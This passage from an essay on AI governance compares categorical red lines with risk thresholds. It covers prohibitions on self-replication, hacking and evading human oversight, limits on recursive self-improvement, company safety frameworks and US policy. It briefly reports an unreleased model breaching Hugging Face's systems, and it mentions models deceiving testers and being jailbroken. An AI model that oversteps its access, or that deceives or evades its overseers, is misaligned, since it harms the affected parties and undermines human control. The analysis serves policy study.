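Drawing the line after the fortieth release achieves little in the first case and leaves the total above one half in the second. The rule helps only if the line comes early, and in reality nobody knows how far along the series the latest model is. Russell, quoted in China Daily (2025), wants governments to draw the lines early in AI development. In February 2026 he told a conference in Paris that test results were already giving "flashing warning signals" (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

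A regulator could solve the arithmetical problem without a flat rule by keeping a running total of the risk and refusing all further releases once it reached, say, 5 per cent. That would not help if the people estimating the risk wanted to go ahead. *Smokey This Is Not Nam Or Already Over the Red Line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible example, in which the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative, so the company asked 16 people whether it could replace an entry-level worker at Anthropic within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic went back to the five, found that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection, and concluded that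 the model had not reached it. The post's author objects that Anthropic did not also go back to the eleven who had said no.

However, Anthropic already had a line. The weak point was judging whether the model had crossed it, and a flat prohibition with an equally vague line would have the same weakness.

One critic of the Global Call saw no natural place to draw a line, and Segerie replied that an arbitrary line would do. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he wrote, the limit is a figure such as one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe per year, and adding or removing a zero would not have mattered much. That is reasonable where a regulator can enforce the figure, but Schelling was thinking of parties with no regulator above them, for whom an arbitrary figure is easy to renegotiate. A limit of one in 10,000 is also a risk threshold, since it permits any risk below that level.

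### Russell's behavioural red lines

Russell, one of the conveners of the Beijing meeting, has done the most to explain what a list of prohibitions should contain. In his Senate statement, he wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. But he conceded that "safe" is too ill-defined to test. A general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways to list, so he proposed listing some things it must definitely not do.

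His examples in 2023 were an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. A system that did any of these would have to come off the market immediately. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

Russell regarded his red lines as necessary for safety but not sufficient, and expected them to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable. Defamation, which otherwise looks out of place in a list meant to prevent catastrophe, makes more sense given this second purpose. A developer who cannot guarantee that a system will never defame anyone probably cannot guarantee much else about it. The nuclear taboo, by contrast, exists only to prevent the act it forbids.

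Russell and eight co-authors set out three criteria in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025):

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly goes against society's norms.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

They also want compliance to be difficult enough that a simple filter on the system's output would not achieve it.

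The nine example lines in the article do not all meet these criteria, as its authors admit. The meaning of the line against advising on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user, as with its Beijing counterpart. Defamation law differs between countries, so defamation fails the test of universality, although Russell had offered it as an obvious case little more than a year earlier. The groups that anti-discrimination law protects also differ between countries. The line against physically attacking people has a possible exception for authorised military use. The lines against self-replication and breaking into computers meet the criteria best, and both were on Russell's original list.

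The criteria of clarity and universality resemble what Schelling looked for in a limit. "Obvious unacceptability" is a less secure criterion, because what people find obviously unacceptable can change, as it did with nuclear weapons after 1945.

### Zeng's four lines

Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and signed the Global Call, thinks that a list needs a theory behind it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, describe the Beijing red lines as "somewhat ad hoc". They start instead from how an AI disaster would unfold: something triggers a failure, the system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity's existence. A red line can remove a trigger, keep people able to react to a failure, or slow the spread. From this they derive four prohibitions:

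- AI must not be able to bypass or mislead effective human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

The first red line covers the Beijing lines on deception and power seeking, the third covers cyberattacks, and the fourth covers replication and weapons. The second is new and includes mass surveillance and manipulation. Other researchers try to give AI systems good values, and Zeng and colleagues see all four red lines as a backstop in case those values fail.

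The more systematic list is also harder to apply. The paper proposing it acknowledges that someone must still define the "critical decisions" that people have to oversee, and specify when society has approved an action that affects masses of people. The fourth line is barely categorical, because applying it requires the case-by-case weighing that a red line is supposed to replace. An official would have to decide which technologies benefit humanity, and the paper would allow research on the others to continue if it were crucial for further AI development.

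### One ban instead of a list

Other supporters of prohibition doubt that any list of forbidden behaviours would be enough. Browne writes in the RUSI article that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three. If he is right, such a list would restrain only systems weak enough for people to control, and the prohibition should be on building stronger ones.

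The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". They define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures. The first signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

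The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". Hardin reports only that 5 per cent support the present state of unregulated development, which is not the same as wanting a race.

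A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published a draft treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. It would restrict the computing power used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems.

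This treaty sets a very low limit on the computing power used to train a model. Developers had already used about four times that amount to train DeepSeek-R1 and five times that amount to train gpt-oss-120B, and neither was the most advanced model of 2025. Since nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous, the drafters preferred to set the limit too low rather than too high. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead in AI, and damage to industry and financial markets. They also concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies and that the political will for this one does not yet exist.

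A limit on computing power is precise, but it measures the danger only indirectly. Schelling's question about ten nuclear weapons applies here too. If 10^24 FLOP is allowed, why not twice as much? The drafters expect governments to ask this, and would let them change the figure during the negotiations or afterwards.

The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026, when a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called on governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once, and on investors to pause their funding, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that AI companies "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and his rivals Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly supported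 him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The coalition replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. Its reasons for a moratorium include fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs as well as the danger to human existence.

The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions. Four concern independent certification, openness about safety, legal liability for harm, and strict controls in sectors such as health and finance. The fifth is a red line, a prohibition on systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outpace efforts to contain it. This prohibition would be narrower than the moratorium and would remain in force after it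 ended.

### Why the Global Call's examples omit superintelligence

In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one reader thought superintelligence was the most important line to draw, since bans on weapons or self-replication might do little to restrain systems that surpass people as people surpass animals. The reader also asked whether the organisers had left it out to attract signatories. Segerie replied that the example on self-improvement covers the systems that would precede superintelligence, but did not address the question about signatories.

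The reader still objected that even a well-defined limit on automated AI research might only delay superintelligence, so it could be better to limit dangerous capability directly. One way would be to measure how well AI agents handle long tasks, such as running a small business, and set the limit at some level of performance.

Another critic complained that the Call named no lines at all. Segerie replied that including a specific one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project", because even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. He then listed some "more aggressive" candidates, including a ban on deploying any system that an international panel of experts gave a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, and a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that developers could build it safely. So he did not object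 in principle to banning superintelligence, although he considered the concept "very blurry".

Prominent people soon backed such a ban by signing the Statement on Superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Harari and the former Irish president Mary Robinson signed both the Statement and the Call, which suggests that the disagreement is more about tactics than aims. The organisers of the Call may still have judged their audience correctly, because they wanted the support of former heads of state and ministers, and Robinson is the only former head of state the Future of Life Institute named in its announcement.

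### From a list to one threshold

After the launch, the Call's organisers kept working towards a list. At one closed session, they encouraged 76 experts from 16 countries to name the AI risks that nobody should ever permit, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

On 24 September 2026, a year after the Call's launch, two of the three organisations behind it, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, joined a third group to publish AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Its main demand, narrower than the Call's, is to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". The signatories still mention manipulation, human rights violations and threats to security, but now as reasons for this one limit. They argue that dealing with those risks takes time, that AI already advances faster than institutions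 can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap.

Self-improvement was one of ten examples in the Call's FAQ, where it also had to cover superintelligence. It has now replaced the whole list. The Future of Life Institute also signed, so supporters of a single ban and supporters of a list could agree on this request. Schelling would probably have approved of having only one limit, since governments can converge on one more easily than on ten.

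The wording, however, has become less absolute, and the signatories now write "limit" rather than "prohibit". They observe that AI companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down. A licensing system would need much the same powers.

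The signatories do not say where the threshold should be, and company limits may be a poor starting point. Under OpenAI's limit, which Segerie has cited as a possible red line, the company halts development when a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept it there for several months. In the invented series of 50 releases, that limit could fall after the fortieth.

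### Is "until it can be done safely" categorical?

The Global Call's definition of a red line allows no exceptions "under any circumstances". A limit that lasts only until self-improvement is safe does not fit this definition, because it ends once a condition is met. The idea of a temporary red line is older than the Call. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, asked which lines nobody should ever cross, "at least until" researchers had solved the problem of aligning AI with human goals.

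A categorical prohibition, as defined earlier, excludes an act whatever its expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability that an act leads to catastrophe, and *s* the highest probability that the rule accepts as safe. A rule of the form "not until it is safe" permits the act when

*p* ≤ *s*,

and the benefit *b* does not appear. While *p* is above *s*, no benefit is large enough to justify the act, and to that extent the rule is categorical. Once *p* has fallen far enough, the act is allowed. Regulators treat new aircraft in this way. Nobody proposes to forbid nuclear attacks until they are safe, because destruction is their purpose.

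Benefits can still influence such a rule indirectly. Governments that choose *s* after seeing what a system is worth may choose a generous figure, and developers who want to proceed may underestimate *p*. To keep benefits out, governments would have to fix *s* in advance and have someone with nothing to gain estimate *p*. The AI Safety Connect signatories want independent verification, which deals with *p*, but they leave *s* open and would use the companies' own limits as a basis for it.

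The Statement on Superintelligence sets a stricter test. It requires a broad scientific consensus, which a single company would find hard to manufacture, although the statement does not specify whose agreement counts or how broad it must be. The prohibition could not end until both of the statement's conditions were met, and it could continue afterwards.

Their second condition, public buy-in, is separate from safety. People might reject a perfectly safe superintelligence because they feared for their jobs, or welcome it because they hoped for cures. Benefits therefore count, but only after scientists have agreed on safety, and the public, rather than the developers, weighs them.

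The signatories disagree about what to call this. Browne presents it as a way to prevent superintelligence "outright". Hardin quotes Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, it is another rule of the form *p* ≤ *s*.

The single bans in the other two proposals would end in different ways. Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China would govern the halt, and Scher and colleagues keep its membership small so that it can change the rules quickly. That would leave the decision to end the halt to the two governments with the most to gain from going ahead. The coalition behind the moratorium mostly sets conditions about institutions, so its halt could end once certifiers were in place and the prohibition on uncontrollable systems was in force, even if no one had made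 the technology safer.

George Quester defines a taboo as a ban that people do not continually reweigh, which still allows the ban to end one day. The Statement on Superintelligence fits this definition fairly well, because nobody would have to reconsider the ban each time a company finished a new model. The threshold that the Call's organisers now want would require a fresh judgement on every frontier model, which the flat rule was meant to avoid.

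## The case for risk thresholds with safeguards

Supporters of thresholds think a good rule should require a fresh judgement on every model. A model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous if anybody can use it, but much less so if its developer has trained it to refuse to help criminals, monitors its use and guards its weights against theft. On this view, a dangerous capability should trigger safeguards, and a developer should stop only if the safeguards are missing or too weak.

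### Three words from Seoul

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI, whose head had signed the Beijing statement. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

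"Unless adequately mitigated" turns a prohibition into a condition. Let *k* be a model's level of some capability and *d* the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Under a ban, nobody may build the model if *k* ≥ *d*. Under the Seoul wording, a company has to hold back only if

*k* ≥ *d* and *p* > *s*,

where *p*, the probability of catastrophe, now takes account of the safeguards, and the company chooses the limit *s*. A company that wants to keep the capability can do so by reducing *p*, which a ban would not allow.

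The companies did promise, as a last resort, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold. But they set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and they assess the remaining risk. They may change their approach as long as they explain why in public. Governments could gain more influence by agreeing on red lines, because the companies have already promised to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreement that their home governments have joined.

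### From a capability to a safeguard

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published frameworks of this kind.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first works out how a capability could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, one such danger is a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then tests a model on each stage of the process, from the idea to the weapon's release. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals.

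If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. These can include refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring of users, limits on access, and security for the model's weights. An internal group of senior staff advises whether the safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. For the most dangerous capabilities, which the company calls Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

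The frameworks differ most at the top of the scale. The table compares OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on automated AI research, the capability behind the proposed red lines on self-improvement.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress |
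| Response | Specify safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Write a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use; tighten security | Log and monitor critical AI development, test the model's behaviour, and publish a risk report that an outsider has reviewed |
| Must development stop? | Yes, until the company has specified those safeguards | No safety case needed for further development, though security must be adequate | Only in certain competitive situations |

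All three companies would allow a model that can automate AI research, and only OpenAI has a general rule that stops development at this threshold.

The thresholds are also hard to apply. To explain a doubled pace, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, making training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. But in July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down by as much. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without triggering this part of the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

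### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI acted on its threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

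OpenAI was also dealing with a security failure. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

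Astra appears to have the ability that the Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to have. Their red line would have kept OpenAI from building it. Under its own threshold, OpenAI began selling Astra 27 days after the first warning, although it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

Supporters of thresholds can point out that OpenAI delayed valuable work, but the threshold was not the only reason for the delay. The two-week pause followed the breach at Hugging Face, and Astra was not the model involved. OpenAI also applied its rule narrowly. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI stopped only some of the work and continued smaller experiments under tighter controls. The wording permits this because the halt can end once OpenAI has written a standard for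 itself. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might already have reached that level.

### Why not just ban the capability?

Astra also illustrates the main argument for thresholds, which is that dangerous abilities are often useful. In one test it found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers. A company that obeyed a ban would not have had such a model, and someone less scrupulous might have found the flaws first. In biology, knowledge that helps an attacker can also help a scientist looking for a cure. The argument is weaker for the ability to deceive testers, because it is hard to think of an honest customer who needs it.

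Supporters add that safeguards improve. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. A ban on the capability would treat the two models alike if both were capable enough to fall under it. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The company relies on further layers of protection to catch those. Safeguards also have to improve faster than the capabilities they contain, because a failure in Astra could do more harm than the same failure in a weaker model.

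Anthropic's handling of autonomous replication illustrates the case against banning too early. In its first policy, published in September 2023, the company made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. Thirteen months later it demoted this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing. It no longer thought that replication, at the level it had first considered, required the stronger safeguards. The original threshold had mainly been a placeholder while the company learned more about the threats.

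If governments had written that threshold into a treaty, they would soon have had to either amend the treaty or enforce a line that its own author considered misplaced. Either could make people take the other lines less seriously. The nuclear taboo avoided this problem because its line did not depend on an estimate of how dangerous each weapon was. It survived the development of very small nuclear weapons, which an expert weighing risks might have exempted. A threshold that developers can correct as they learn is more accurate, but it gives rivals less of a focal point.

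### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to judge 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. The questionnaire distinguished a capability threshold, which takes account of adequate mitigations, from a red line, which marks capabilities as unacceptable "regardless of mitigations". The Seoul wording on mitigations makes the same distinction.

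Participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them. They also warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Most thought a company should disclose when it had crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. They therefore left open whether the company should stop, which is the most important question for a comparison with red lines.

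Experts answered the survey in September and October 2024. It did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, and Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that they were. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would design a threshold than of whether they would prefer one to a prohibition.

Measuring the risk is another obstacle. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of a meltdown because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each is. A general-purpose AI system can fail in too many ways for anyone to do the same. This weakens Segerie's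 comparison with nuclear safety, where regulators have an accepted way to estimate the risk.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that combines a measurable threshold with expert judgement. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would come under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

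The computing limit matters less here than in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid training above its limit whatever the model could do. That fits the survey, in which experts widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Choosing a figure would still be difficult. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so the highest was 10,000 times the lowest. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, the judgement the institutes would have to make.

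### When developers rewrite the conditions

A developer that sets its own conditions can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would have had to stop even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February with a version without that unilateral commitment.

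Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

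Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

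The new policy also brings benefits back into the decision. In its risk reports, Anthropic explains whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". In the earlier notation, this is the test *b* > *c*, which a categorical rule excludes. As a check, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. An outside expert must also review a report on a highly capable model if the company has withheld important information from the public version.

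In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep. This is a reasonable defence of the new text, but it concedes a lot to supporters of red lines, because if competition would have made Anthropic break the old commitment, that commitment was never categorical.

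*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one goal of the old commitments was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company would declare that training a more capable model without them would be unsafe, and the prospect of having to stop would push its staff to build them. That pressure is weaker if staff know that the company can revise the policy before the deadline. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed how it defines the threshold for automated AI research. One change allowed the trust to demand an outside review, so not all of them gave the company more freedom.

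OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already contained a clause under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 per cent. Criminals will choose the rival's model. OpenAI could then argue that lowering its own rate to 70 per cent would add very little risk, and it would still be more protective than the rival. If another company released a model that blocked 40 per cent, OpenAI could make the same argument again. The weaker a rival's safeguards are, the easier it is for a company to show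 that lowering its own would make little difference.

Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account. When it assesses whether criminals could misuse a model, it may consider whether equally capable public models have weaker safeguards. For automated research, it does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors in a release decision, but it may accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models are no more secure. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

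Restraint over poison gas was also conditional, but "no gas" is a rule that is either kept or broken. Safeguards can be weakened gradually, so developers who loosen theirs in response to a rival's weaker safeguards have no obvious place to stop.

### What an outside body would change

If an outside body set the thresholds, developers could no longer rewrite them. If the body covered every frontier developer, none could use a careless competitor as an excuse. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind wants the whole field to adopt its strictest security recommendation. The companies risk little by making these requests while no such body exists, but the requests show that they see the same weakness in voluntary frameworks as their critics do.

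The result would still not be a red line in Schuett and colleagues' sense, because good enough safeguards would make the capability acceptable. It could serve as a red line while nobody had those safeguards, if the body fixed *s* in advance and could halt training as well as release.

This arrangement suits cyberattacks fairly well. Defenders need the capability, safeguards already stop many attempts at misuse, and people can usually repair the damage from a failure. It suits loss of control less well, because one failure might be irreversible and small risks accepted with each release can add up to a large one. The lack of an agreed way to estimate *p* is also more serious there. A body that insisted on proof would have to refuse every model near the threshold, so its rule would work as a ban. If it accepted the best available estimate, it would approve models largely on evidence from the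 companies that built them.

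## The case against international AI red lines

Supporters of red lines, and many supporters of thresholds, want an outside body with authority over every frontier developer. The leading developers are American, and the US government rejects the idea of such a body. Other critics doubt that restricting AI models is the best way to protect people, or think that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI.

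### Sovereignty and central control

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many speakers, including the South Korean president and the British deputy prime minister, wanted formal controls on military uses of AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control."

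He gave his reasons in the rest of the speech, recorded in the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A flourishing future, he said, would come from free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations" rather than from "bureaucratic management". He argued that too much regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that hold back progress.

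The United States has kept to this position. In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (AFP, 2026). In July all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a dialogue on AI governance. The United States took part only at working level, and its delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

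The worry about tyranny is serious. A body that could stop any developer in the world would be very powerful, and a government that captured it could keep the technology for itself. Scher and colleagues list authoritarian abuse among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty. The worry that the UN is too slow is also reasonable. As the Stimson Center points out, many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams, and AI changes faster than diplomats can agree.

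Competition with China is another reason, because if only one country kept to a limit, the other would gain an advantage. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Transformer quotes, says too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or "have been influenced by Chinese companies". China wants the UN to play the central role.

Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the same Security Council meeting, replied to such worries by calling for better ways to check that states keep their agreements, since "countries may not trust each other". He noted that nuclear arms control had needed them too. He answered the argument about sovereignty by warning governments not to cede theirs to AI companies or to the models those companies deploy. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where states had agreed on rules and built institutions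 to manage a dangerous technology.

None of this answers the objection to a central body, but a prohibition may not need one. No agency enforces the nuclear taboo, and Schelling studied limits that held between enemies with no authority above them. Kratsios spoke of cooperation between statesmen, and the United States signs international texts on AI when it agrees with the terms. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A few governments could agree to a specific prohibition without creating the kind of body Kratsios rejects. However, the Global Call's organisers have in mind a treaty that would create such a body, with inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

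### Washington's own limits

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation. He had put off signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it might weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release, but the final order allows up to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

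Under the order, officials use classified tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide what level of ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that says the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Tanner and colleagues note that the order states no purpose for the 30 days other than determining whether the model is covered.

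Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a discussion by a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

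Neither measure is a red line. The order does not forbid any capability; it only means that the government may get early access to models that reach the threshold. The letter named two models and a class of users, and the ban ended once more safeguards were in place. This is the conditional rule that supporters of thresholds favour, except that the government sets the limit and does not publish it. A classified threshold cannot be a focal point either, because a rival government cannot settle on a line it cannot see.

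The measures are closer to a licence than to a red line, though in law the United States has neither. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. As of October, the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders could not say which models it covered. Developers formally take part voluntarily, but a company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to ask for approval first. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they must show and can challenge a refusal, whereas the conditions here are secret. Even before the letter, Heath (2026) had objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids normal rulemaking.

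The US government evidently accepts limits on AI when it sets them itself, but is less willing to accept limits set by companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI developers that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. That would make it harder for a developer acting alone to uphold a red line on military or surveillance uses. The June letter must also have looked a lot like centralised control to users abroad, who lost access to two models because of a decision in Washington.

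Cody concludes from the reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Someone who favours red lines could see this as a reason to make limits international, but others take it as a reason to stop relying on limits.

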